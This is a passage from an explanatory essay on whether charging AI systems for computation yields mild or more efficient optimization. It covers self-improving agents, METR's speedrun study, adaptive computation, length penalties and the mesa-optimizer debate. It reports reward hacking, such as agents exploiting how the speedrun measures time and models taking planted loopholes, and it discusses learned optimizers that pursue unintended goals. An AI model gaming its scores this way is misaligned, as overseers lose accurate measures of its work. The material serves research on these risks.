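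Kinniment acknowledges this limit and says that keeping the total risk low would require a very low risk at each step, a limited number of steps, or some further technique to preserve the mildness. An agent that shuts down after finishing its task would take few steps, but one that runs for months would take a great many and would also gain the most from a better algorithm.

Like satisficing, the argument also depends on the order in which the agent considers plans. It assumes the agent draws plans at random, but a capable agent would use what it knows to decide where to look first. If it already knew that rewriting its code or renting an outside server usually helps, it might consider that plan first, and a low bar would not stop it from choosing that plan. Kinniment does not expect a straightforward version of her idea to produce stable mildness in real agents, although she is weakly to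 moderately positive about the research direction.

### Systems that researchers score on cost and speed

Researchers have built agents that edit their own code and are scored partly on cost. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a program that calls large language models and gives them tools for writing software. At each iteration, the best version yet reads the records of earlier versions, then chooses and implements an improvement to the program's code, leaving the language models unchanged.

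Robeyns and colleagues rank the versions by the utility

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds),

where the score runs from 0 to 1 and the cost and time are per problem. The program cancels any attempt that reaches 300 seconds, and the utility of that attempt is halved. With these weights, one extra percentage point on the benchmarks is worth as much as saving 20 cents or 6 seconds per problem.

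The run lasted 15 iterations. The table compares the initial agent with the last two versions. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of software engineering problems, and Robeyns and colleagues used a random 50 of them. The other rows are averages across all their benchmarks.

| | Initial agent | Iteration 14 | Iteration 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 17% | 53% | 51% |
| Cost per problem | $1.91 | $2.20 | $1.70 |
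| Time per problem | 130 seconds | 117 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Tokens per problem | 240,000 | 250,000 | 300,000 |

The version with the highest score on these problems cost more per problem than the initial agent. The last version cost 11% less, although it processed 25% more tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. It reused a slightly larger share of them from a cache, which is cheaper than processing them anew. The agent became more efficient in that it solved more problems per dollar, but it is not clear that it used less computation.

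Much of the early gain came from faster file editing and lower agent cost. The initial agent could only overwrite whole files, which was slow and used many tokens, so it soon wrote tools that changed just the relevant lines. Robeyns and colleagues note that their short time limit had probably held down the initial scores. Under such a limit, saving time also raises the score because the agent gets further before the cutoff. This fits the ticket model, in which more efficient search improves results as well as lowering costs. Robeyns and colleagues report no run without the cost and time terms, so the experiment does not show how much those terms contributed.

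Development cost about $7,000, which the utility function did not count. The last version saved 21 cents per problem, so it would need to work on about 33,000 problems to recover that amount through lower costs alone. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, the agent found little to improve, apparently because the underlying models already did well on them.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system from 2025, comes closer to improving the model it runs on. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results and keeps the best for further changes. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average. The kernel, a small program for one heavy operation, multiplies matrices, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them into blocks. The speedup cuts the kernel's running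 time by about 19%, and total training time by less. AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

People set the objective in both systems. Robeyns and colleagues chose the weights in the utility function, told the agent to improve itself, and used the utility only to pick which version would continue. In AlphaEvolve, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator that scores each new program. Both systems show that automated search can find efficiency gains when the score rewards them, but neither shows an agent deciding to improve itself to escape a penalty.

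### What it costs to find an improvement

A compute charge leads to self-improvement only if the gain exceeds the cost of development. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published some evidence about that cost by comparing people and AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. Contributors to this public project try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

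METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind every contribution, including theirs. METR put the cost of a 1% speed-up at very roughly 16 hours of labor, or $2,500. At that cost, a 1% speed-up pays for itself once it is applied to $250,000 worth of computation. If a charge doubled the price of computation but not the price of labor, the speed-up would pay for itself after half as much computation.

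The agents' results were modest. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for computation and model fees, and they started from a version that trained in about 86 seconds. METR then estimated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would have achieved the same improvement for the same money. The agent is the cheaper choice only below that budget. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two newest, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved speed-ups of about 1.5% and 1%.

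These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1% gain cost people only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. METR also thinks its setup made the agents run experiments inefficiently, and the starting version already contained some improvements found by AI. The low horizons are therefore weak evidence about what a well-designed agent could do, but they suggest that these models could not cheaply find large improvements in code that people had already optimized.

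A charge on all computation might also discourage agents from improving themselves while hardly slowing the engineers who supply them with better algorithms. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, and the models' own computation made up the rest. Doubling the price of all computation would therefore nearly double an agent's development cost and cancel most of the extra incentive to improve. By contrast, the two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computation across 25 records between them, or about $280 per record. Their labor averaged 24 hours, worth $3,600, on each of the six records that METR asked about.

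Agents also seem to run out of improvements sooner than people do. METR explains this with a model of apple picking, in which an agent can reach only the lower apples. The agent does well on a small budget, but a second run doesn't double the gain, because it has already picked what it can reach. The contributors' cost for a 1% gain stayed surprisingly stable as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, though METR doubts this would hold over a much wider range.

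Some of the agents' gains exploited the way the speedrun measures time. They included stopping as soon as the model first reached the accuracy target, and freezing part of the network just before that point. METR regards these as a special case of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The project's maintainer would reject them as brittle. He judged that about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5 was worth keeping. A penalty on running time would also reward the changes he would reject, unless someone checked them.

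Reports from inside AI companies give larger figures. METR cites Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model, in which staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain. It also cites a report that the model led to an eightfold increase in the amount of code merged into the company's software. METR advises caution with both figures because the first is self-reported and the amount of code is a poor guide to research progress. Both figures also describe people working with AI, which METR's experiment left out.

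The compute needed to test changes may be falling. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) identifies evaluating each change as the most resource-intensive part of agent self-improvement and replaces it with a language model that compares candidates in pairs. Its agent reached 35% on the programming benchmark Polyglot after less than 50 hours of processor time. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) predicts which proposed edits are worth pursuing from eight features of the edit and the success rate of the agent that proposed it. The agents selected this way solved 87.0% of held-out programming problems, compared with 84.2% when selection relied on the success rate alone. If testing takes less compute, so does development, and a smaller charge would be enough to make self-improvement worthwhile. Testing this way may also let through more changes that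 don't really help, as METR found with the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

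## What training under a compute charge selects for

A compute penalty in the training score favors whichever parameters score best after the penalty, whether or not the model represents the penalty. The penalty no longer applies once training ends, but the model still uses little computation because its parameters produce that behavior.

### Less computation or better computation

Suppose training can reach three versions of a model. The first guesses, the second works through each problem at length, and the third uses a compact method that is almost as accurate as the second. The numbers in this example are invented.

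| | Task score | Computation | Net score at price 0 | Net score at price 0.01 | Net score at price 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Long method | 0.90 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −1.10 |
| Compact method | 0.88 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

The compact method has the best net score at any penalty rate between about 0.0013 and 0.095. If training never finds it, the long method scores best up to a rate of 0.021, and guessing scores best above that. At a rate of 0.05, the penalty therefore selects a more efficient computation if training can find the compact method. Otherwise it selects guessing, which only reduces the amount of computation.

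If training always found the parameters with the highest task score, a compute penalty could only lower that score or leave it unchanged. Real training does not always find them, so a penalty might steer gradient descent toward a method that it would otherwise have missed. A shorter method might also work better on new problems. For trained models, the claim that a penalty raises total optimization therefore depends on how training behaves in practice.

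### A cost of time in the loss

An early version of such a penalty comes from Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and normally performs one update per item. Graves let the network repeat the update. After each one, a halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network moves on to the next item when these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Its output is an average of the intermediate outputs, weighted mostly by the halting numbers. Training minimizes

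loss = task loss + τ × ponder cost,

where τ is the price of computation. The ponder cost is the number of updates plus a remainder between 0 and 1, which gives gradient descent something it can adjust smoothly. Without this cost, the network would tend to keep computing for as long as possible.

In the parity test, networks had to decide whether a list of up to 64 ones and minus ones contained an odd number of ones. Networks limited to a single update got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With repeated updates and a compute penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. Lower penalties produced more accurate networks. Graves speculated that higher penalties led networks to process larger chunks of the list in each update, which would be a more efficient method, but he did not look inside the networks to check.

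The addition task gives clearer evidence of efficiency. The networks solved it perfectly at every penalty he tried, and at the highest penalties they used about one more update for each extra digit, as he would expect from an efficient method of long addition. They also needed fewer training examples at higher penalties. On a task with chains of logic gates, however, high penalties only reduced computation. The networks fell to one update per input and performed no better than ordinary networks. None of these tests shows a higher penalty raising the final task score.

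The networks also learned to get around one version of the compute penalty. Graves tried treating the halting numbers as probabilities of stopping and penalizing the expected number of updates. The networks set the first number just below the threshold, which made the expected number of updates close to one, and then did a lot more computation with little added penalty. The final update received very little weight in the average, so the networks made its values much larger to compensate.

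Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the direct price with a preferred distribution of stopping times:

loss = expected task loss + β × KL(stopping times ‖ preferred distribution).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The preferred distribution is geometric, with an average of 1/λ steps for a chosen λ. The KL term can penalize stopping too early as well as too late. Banino and colleagues argue that simply minimizing the number of steps is not necessarily a good objective.

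On the parity task, networks trained toward an average of 10 steps settled at roughly 3, while networks trained toward an average of about 1 failed to solve the task. A network trained on lists of up to 48 elements and tested on lists of 49 to 96 increased its computation to about 5 steps and remained almost perfectly accurate, so training for efficiency had not put a fixed cap on the number of steps it could use.

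PonderNet and a similar model using Graves's method both solved all 20 question-answering tasks in bAbI, but PonderNet used 1,658 steps and the other model used 10,161. This also supports the claim about efficiency, although it compares two ways of limiting computation rather than training with and without a compute charge.

### Atari agents that choose when to decide

In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2026), Orenstein, Chen and colleagues penalized game-playing agents for computation and gave them a way to use less of it. They started with DQN, a method that learns to estimate the future reward from each available action. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and DQN chooses an action every 5 frames, or 12 times per second.

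The modified agent, Compute DQN, chooses an action and whether to repeat it for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. Each decision subtracts a fixed penalty c from the agent's reward, and repeating an action adds no penalty. The researchers set c for each game by dividing the total reward of a fully trained DQN by the number of decisions it made. This penalty is high enough to reduce that DQN's total reward to about zero.

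This design applies the compute penalty in both places a designer can put it, where it affects which parameters training favors and also enters the agent's estimates of each choice's value. The network stays the same size, so the agent cannot reduce the compute that each decision takes and can only choose when to decide.

Orenstein and colleagues trained both agents for 40 million decisions on each of 46 games, with 10 runs per game.

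| | DQN | Compute DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in training, per game | 40 million | 40 million |
| Frames of play in training, per game | 200 million | 262 million to 1.34 billion |
| Decisions per second of play | 12 | 3.6 |
| Average score, relative to a human player | 189% | 233% |

Compute DQN scored higher than DQN on 75% of the games while making less than a third as many decisions per second. The largest gain was 487%, on Amidar, and the largest loss was 30%, on Demon Attack. The comparison leaves out three games on which DQN had scored below 10% of the human level. Compute DQN did better on two of those, Asteroids and Montezuma's Revenge, and worse on Private Eye.

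The agents learned to decide more often when their decisions mattered. In Pong, the agent made more decisions just before the ball reached its paddle and fewer after hitting it, even when the researchers switched off learning and exploration. It first learned to play well, then learned to do so with fewer decisions. In Breakout, the agent halved its decision rate within the first million decisions, when they did not yet earn enough reward to offset the compute penalty, and raised the rate again as its play improved.

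The higher scores are harder to interpret than the lower decision rate. Compute DQN skipped more frames, so it saw more of each game for the same number of decisions, which may explain some of the improvement. But Orenstein and colleagues found no apparent link between how much compute an agent saved on a game and how much its score improved, which counts against this as the main explanation. They also trained DQN at a fixed 4 decisions per second. Compute DQN still scored higher on 61% of 44 games, but did much worse on Centipede. The modified version of Rainbow, a stronger relative of DQN, scored higher on 57% of games at just over 2 decisions per second.

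None of these comparisons separates the effect of the charge from the effect of being able to repeat actions. The baselines have neither, and earlier research had found that repeating actions can help agents explore and learn which actions led to a reward. The test that comes closest to separating them varied the charge from 0.1 to 10 times its usual level, in shorter runs on three games. Higher charges led to fewer decisions. High charges also lowered the score in Breakout and Asterix, while the score in Pong hardly changed.

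The experiment is good evidence for the claim about efficiency, but only weak evidence that a charge raises total optimization, because the price test suggests that the gains in score came mostly from the new actions rather than the charge. It does not test whether a charge produces something close to a maximizer, since scoring higher than DQN does not show how close an agent is to the best possible play.

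### Shorter searches for the same plans

A designer can also select for efficiency without a compute penalty, by keeping only results that are good enough and took less compute than before. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond A\** with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and called the result Searchformer.

They began with A-star, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. They recorded as text the steps it took on Sokoban puzzles, in which a worker must push boxes onto docks and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The transformer learned to write out the whole search, including failed branches, followed by a plan.

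The model then generated 32 sequences for each training puzzle. If the shortest of these ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the original, it replaced the original in the training data. The researchers trained the model for another 10,000 steps on the new data, and did this three times. The table shows results for the model with 45 million parameters on 200 new puzzles. A puzzle counts as solved optimally if any of 64 attempts ended in an optimal plan, and the last column uses the shortest trace from those attempts.

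| | Puzzles solved optimally | Length of A-star's trace ÷ length of the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plans alone | 86.8% | – |
| Trained to imitate A-star | 90.8% | 0.92 |
| After round 1 | 93.5% | 1.06 |
| After round 2 | 93.4% | 1.18 |
| After round 3 | 93.7% | 1.34 |

On average, the final model's traces were 26.8% shorter than A-star's when both reached an optimal plan. The model had found a way to search that its teacher did not use. But it did not use less computation than the A-star program, because a transformer performs millions of arithmetic operations to write each token, and an ordinary solver handles these puzzles easily.

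Searchformer supports the claim about efficiency more directly than the Atari agents do, because its selection rule held plan quality fixed. The rise from 90.8% to 93.7% is weak evidence for the claim about total optimization, because most of it came in the first round, while the traces kept getting shorter in later rounds. The gain might also come from additional practice, since the reported results include no model that had the same extra training on sequences chosen without regard to length. An optimal plan is also the best the task allows, and the designers required one from the start, so that requirement did not come from the pressure for shorter traces.

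*Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) later shortened the search less directly, by training a transformer on traces with randomly chosen parts missing. On new 30-by-30 mazes, the model found optimal plans 97.6% of the time, compared with 93.3% for Searchformer, and used 45.5% fewer reasoning steps. Both systems search in written text, so these results are weak evidence about whether a compute charge favors search inside a network.

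### Reasoning models with and without a length penalty

Every token in a reasoning model's chain of thought takes computation. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers tends to make the chain of thought longer, so developers often add a length penalty.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared models that differed in their length control but otherwise had matched training. One of their methods uses the reward

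reward = correctness − β × length × max(a, 1/G),

where correctness is 1 or 0, a is the share of attempts at that problem that are correct, and G is the number of attempts. The price of a token is therefore higher on easy problems. Setting β to zero removes the penalty and gives the baseline.

With the best penalty setting, the model Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using about 6,600 tokens per answer. Without a penalty, it scored 19.5% and used over 12,000 tokens.

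On AIME 2025 the pattern reversed, and accuracy rose almost steadily with reasoning length, from 13.3% for the shortest-reasoning version of the same model to 21.5% for the longest. Nohara and colleagues suggest that these harder problems might need still more reasoning. For a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized version on the other benchmarks. The 24.7% figure also comes from the best of several penalty strengths, and a year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than two problems.

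The case for the penalty is weaker when a model is sampled repeatedly. The researchers recorded both the accuracy of individual answers and the most common answer to each problem. As reasoning grew longer, the most common answer kept getting more accurate, even where individual accuracy had leveled off or fallen. Longer reasoning moved the center of the distribution toward the right answer but made individual answers more scattered. The penalized model may therefore be better for a user who takes one answer, but worse for one who samples many and takes a vote.

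These results support the claim about efficiency. They also give some support to the claim about total optimization, because they show that a compute penalty can sometimes improve a single answer. The effect depends on the model, the problems and how people use the answers, and accuracy fell when the penalty was strong enough.

Other training runs produced shorter answers but lost accuracy. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) reports runs that penalized each answer by its length as a fraction of the maximum, with accuracy weighted either two or five times as heavily as the penalty. In both cases, the model cut its tokens aggressively and accuracy fell to zero. A correct answer of maximum length would still have gained more from accuracy than it lost to the penalty, so the collapse probably came from the path that training took, because each token added to the penalty immediately while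 accuracy improved only if the whole chain of reasoning worked.

The paper concludes that hard limits work better than penalties, but this seems too general. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), rewarding the shortest reasoning also drove its length to zero, and a two-sided penalty cut the length by 60% but lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. A one-sided penalty preserved answer quality. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that the distribution of a penalty also matters. Spreading the penalty evenly across reasoning steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4% with 4,676 tokens, while the paper's own uneven method gave the same accuracy with 3,486.

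Token counts alone are not enough to distinguish these outcomes. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that predicts search queries, points out that a chain of reasoning may be short because the user's intent is obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input.

### The energy cost of neurons

Neural tissue takes energy to run, so computation has always carried a penalty in evolution. Von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, estimated from brain scans that a pigeon neuron uses about a third as much glucose as an average mammalian one. Birds can therefore run many neurons on a small energy budget, which fits the idea that a penalty can lead to better computation. Other animals have lost neural tissue, such as the cave form of the Mexican cavefish, which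 lives in the dark with little food and no longer has eyes. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated that vision takes 15% of resting metabolism in a one-gram fish of the same species with eyes, and 5% in an 8.5-gram one. The cave form saves most of that energy. These cases bear only loosely on the claim about efficiency, because birds and mammals differ in many ways besides the energy penalty, no lineage has evolved without that penalty, and a neuron's glucose use does not show how much useful computation it performs.

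### Whether a charge makes exploitation worse

Mild optimization is meant to stop a system from pushing a flawed objective to extremes. Researchers could test whether a compute penalty helps by training the same model on the same flawed objective at several penalty strengths and measuring how often and how far it exploits the flaw. None of the experiments above did this, and nobody appears to have published such a test. The evidence that a penalty makes systems more efficient therefore doesn't show whether it makes them more or less dangerous when their goal is wrong.

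A compute penalty probably encourages a model to exploit a flaw when that takes less computation than doing the task, and discourages it when that takes more. Suppose that honest work gets a reward of 0.80 with 5,000 tokens, and an exploit gets 0.78 with 500. Without a penalty, training favors honest work. With a penalty above about 0.0000044 per token, it favors the exploit.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) found in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* that models generally needed less reasoning to exploit a planted loophole than to solve the task. They did not test a compute penalty, but their results suggest that such a penalty could easily favor exploitation.

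Other exploits require extra length. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compared training with and without a length penalty. Without the penalty, answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length, apparently because the reward favored long answers. With the penalty, answers were shorter and grew along with the reasoning. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names emotions learned to list many words, because its scoring rule ignored synonyms and each extra word was another chance to match. The researchers added a penalty on the number of words to discourage this. In both cases the penalty worked against a flaw that rewarded length and that the designers already knew about.

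*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides tools for a more general test. It measures how often agents exploit flaws in tasks that involve several steps and tools. It compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning, and finds substantially more exploitation in R1-Zero. Researchers could make the same comparison between models trained with and without a compute penalty. They would also need to measure how severe each exploit was, because a penalty could make exploits rarer but more severe.

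## Whether penalties on length or on run time favor internal search

A penalty favors a search procedure inside a trained network only if search can do the task while using little of what the penalty measures. Search procedures tend to have short descriptions but take a long time to run, so a penalty on the length of a model's description is more likely to favor them than a penalty on its run time.

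*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the main argument for expecting internal search and introduced the term mesa-optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. This definition concerns internal structure rather than behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because a human designer did the searching in advance. Similarly, a network trained by gradient descent (the base optimizer) may only apply heuristics, which are learned rules that map a situation to an action. If the network searches for good actions itself, it is a mesa-optimizer.

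For mild optimization, the difference between heuristics and internal search matters most in unfamiliar situations. Heuristics that worked in training may simply fail there, while a mesa-optimizer can search for new and possibly extreme ways to reach its objective. That objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on. In one of the paper's examples, every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to look for red things.

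### Search as a compressed policy

Some tasks need a complicated policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training generally favors simpler models, so it has some tendency to find a compressed version of that policy. A search procedure is one such version, because the model stores a way to find the right action instead of the action for each situation. The model can also work out the important features of its environment at run time, so it needs less stored knowledge.

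How much search compresses the policy depends on the task. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so search doesn't make the policy shorter. Chess has far too many positions to store a move for each, but tree search guided by heuristics can choose a move in any of them. Search can't help a network learn random labels, because the labels share no structure that a shorter procedure could use.

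*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs a formal example from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every three-term clause in a formula holds. A very simple circuit can compute the reward, but computing the optimal policy is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. With 20 variables, a short program can try all 1,048,576 assignments, while a table of answers would need an entry for each of the 2⁹¹²⁰ formulas that can be built from the 9,120 possible clauses. The program is far shorter than the table, but each extra variable doubles the number of assignments it has to try, so a network with limited run time could use this kind of search only when there are few variables.

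A related result in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is that in some environments, no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can compute the optimal Q-function, the future reward to expect from each action. The proof relies on such circuits being unable to compute a majority vote. A single artificial neuron can compute one, so the result is weaker evidence about neural networks than it might seem.

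Search can have the shorter description even when the environment is not diverse. Hubinger and colleagues describe a training environment with one maze, where the model has to output a path from start to finish. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn has a longer description than a general procedure for finding paths, which is fairly short. Strong selection for short descriptions might therefore produce a model that can solve all mazes after training on only one.

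Some invented numbers show how this depends on the penalty. Suppose the path has 10,000 junctions with two exits each, so the list of turns takes 10,000 bits to store and 10,000 steps to output. A search program takes 2,000 bits to store but 200,000 steps to run. If a is the penalty per bit of description and b is the penalty per step, the search program has the lower total penalty when

2,000a + 200,000b < 10,000a + 10,000b.

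The list is useless in any other maze, but in the training maze it outputs the same path as the search program. Their task scores are therefore equal, and the penalty alone decides which one training favors. A penalty on length alone favors search, and a penalty on run time alone favors the list. When both are penalized, the preference switches from the list to search once the penalty per bit is about 24 times the penalty per step.

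Hubinger and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. They hypothesize that penalizing description length favors mesa-optimizers and that penalizing run time disfavors them, because a time penalty gives the base optimizer a reason to do more precomputation. (They also offer a speculative conjecture that the smallest circuit for a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer.)

A length penalty on a reasoning model's chain of thought penalizes run time, not the length of the model's description. Graves's ponder cost and the Atari agents' penalty per decision also penalize run time. If the hypothesis is right, all three should discourage search, at least in the computation they cover.

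### Dividing the work between training and run time

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when training would rely on search. They measure optimization in bits, as Yudkowsky does, and hypothesize that each level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Those bits can come from training, search at run time, or both.

The base optimizer has P bits to spend on N types of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of search takes f(x) of those bits. The rest go into tuning the network's policy, and the N task types have to share them. The network can apply all x bits of its search to whichever task it faces, so each task receives

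(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training finds the x that maximizes this total. As N grows, tuning contributes less to each task, so search becomes more attractive.

The paper does not choose a function for f or add a penalty. The calculations from here on extend its model and do not come from the paper.

Suppose f(x) = x², so each additional bit of search is harder to train than the last, and P = 10,000. Search cannot exceed 100 bits, because f(100) uses the entire training budget. Below that limit, the best x is N/2, where N is the number of task types. With 100 task types, x is 50, which takes 2,500 bits of training. The remaining 7,500 bits provide 75 bits of tuning per task, so each task receives 125 bits in total.

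With a penalty of 0.6 per bit of run-time search, training instead maximizes

(P − x²)/N + x − 0.6x.

The penalty lowers the best x from 50 to 20, which removes 60% of the search. The total falls only about 7%, to 116, because training does more of the optimization and tuning rises from 75 to 96 bits per task.

| Task types | Search without penalty | Total without penalty | Search with penalty of 0.6 | Total with penalty of 0.6 | Total with no search |
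|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 2 | 1,001.6 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 20 | 116 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 82 | 50 |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With 1,000 task types, the same penalty has no effect. The last bit of search takes about 200 bits of training, which would otherwise give each task only 0.2 bits of tuning. That bit of search is still worth 0.4 bits after the penalty, so it remains the better use of training. The penalty reduces search only when it exceeds 0.8. At 0.9, x falls to 50 and the total to 57.5. At 1 or above, the network does no search and each task receives 10 bits of tuning.

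A run-time penalty is therefore least useful for general-purpose systems, the ones people worry about most. On a narrow range of tasks, it can replace most of the search with tuning, with little loss of performance. But on a very diverse range, a small penalty leaves the search unchanged and a large one removes most of the system's ability, so the designer would have a strong reason to keep the penalty small.

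Efficiency gains also weaken the penalty. If training produced a model that did each bit of search with a hundredth of the computation, a penalty of 0.6 per bit would fall to 0.006. With 100 task types, x would then go back up to 49.7.

A penalty on stored tuning has the opposite effect on search. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 for each bit of tuning that a task receives, and the search procedure is exempt. With 100 task types, x rises from 50 to 62.5, while the total falls slightly, to about 123. A description penalty can therefore produce a stronger mesa-optimizer, but no penalty in this model can raise the total, because training without a penalty already maximizes it.

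Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge making many questionable simplifying assumptions, including that f does not depend on the environment. They assume this because a search procedure looks much the same wherever a system uses it. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the forum version of this part of the paper, called the assumption false. Satisfiability problems are hard in general but easy when every clause has only two terms, so an optimizer for a restricted environment can be much simpler. A co-author replied that f certainly varies, but that the amount of optimization needed probably varies more across tasks.

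The assumption that every task type needs a completely different policy seems weaker. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with a single policy, predicting text. When tuning for one task also helps with others, the effective N is smaller. A thousand tasks that overlap enough to behave like 100 would move from the bottom row of the table to the second, where the penalty works.

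The model also treats search and tuning as separate contributions that add up, but they can interact. In a chess program, for example, training a better evaluation of positions makes each step of the search more useful.

The fixed penalty per bit also understates how much computation search takes. With random search, going from 20 bits to 50 takes about a billion times as much computation, so a penalty on computation would restrict random search much more severely than it does in the table.

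### Search under a fixed compute budget

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) argues that the compression argument leaves out computation. He defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best one. Search programs look attractive when only length matters, but the shortest program for a task can be extremely slow. His example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting procedure, but sorting ten different items takes 3,628,800 shuffles on average.

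Vendrov thinks people expect short search programs because human programmers write them. A programmer's time is usually worth more than the computer's, so programmers prefer code that is short and easy to analyze. Gradient descent instead looks for the parameters that come closest to solving the task within limits on computation and memory. In his illustration, the network can perform up to 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiply-adds each and has 100 kilobytes of working memory. Computation used to compare candidates can't also be used to run a better policy.

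His figures allow 5 billion multiply-adds per answer. A network that compared 1,000 plans could use at most 5 million on each, while one that went straight to an answer could use a policy a thousand times larger. Which would do better depends on the task, but even without a penalty, search uses compute that could otherwise go to a larger policy. Unlike a compute penalty, a fixed budget gives a network no benefit for leaving part of it unused.

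Vendrov's conclusion covers search but not control, which he illustrates with a thermostat that compares the current temperature with a target and acts on the difference. Gradient descent could still produce goal-directed systems of that kind. He also thinks search might develop in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where no shortcut does better than search. He distinguishes gradient descent from evolution, which selects for short descriptions because it has to pass the design of a brain through a much smaller genome. Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that deep learning has no such bottleneck, because it sets each weight directly.

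### Guided search and the word "search"

Several replies to Vendrov objected to treating programs as either pure search or no search. One commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to search much more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that programs lie on a continuum, but he would not call a network very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent and then acted, because most of the optimization would come from whatever set up the starting point.

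Three days after publishing the post, Vendrov also added two arguments from John Wentworth to his caveats. The first is that general-purpose heuristics exist. For example, a program solving a maze can ignore the walls to estimate how far each corridor is from the exit, then use those straight-line distances to decide which corridors to try. Dropping constraints works for many kinds of problem, so a short program can generate heuristics instead of storing them. The second is that search is recursive. Solving a large problem often involves solving smaller ones, and a single procedure that accepts any goal can be reused for each.

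Wentworth defines search more broadly than Vendrov does, as any process that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. In the comments on Vendrov's post, supporters of this definition called enumerating actions "wildly inefficient" and noted that people spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov replied that people who evaluate only a few dozen possibilities are not doing much search. He also thought it would be strange to call Gauss-Jordan elimination search, since it calculates the solution to a set of linear equations without trying any candidates.

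Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "search" means. Vendrov and another commenter disagreed about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing itself. The commenter thought that its policy network clearly searched even without the tree search its designers added, while Vendrov expected that it did not. When the commenter suggested that they were partly disagreeing about the word, Vendrov answered that it was "probably definitions". Hubinger, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), called optimization notoriously difficult to define. *Searching for Search* (2022) concludes that researchers do not really know what search is and that the range of search algorithms is probably much wider than the usual examples.

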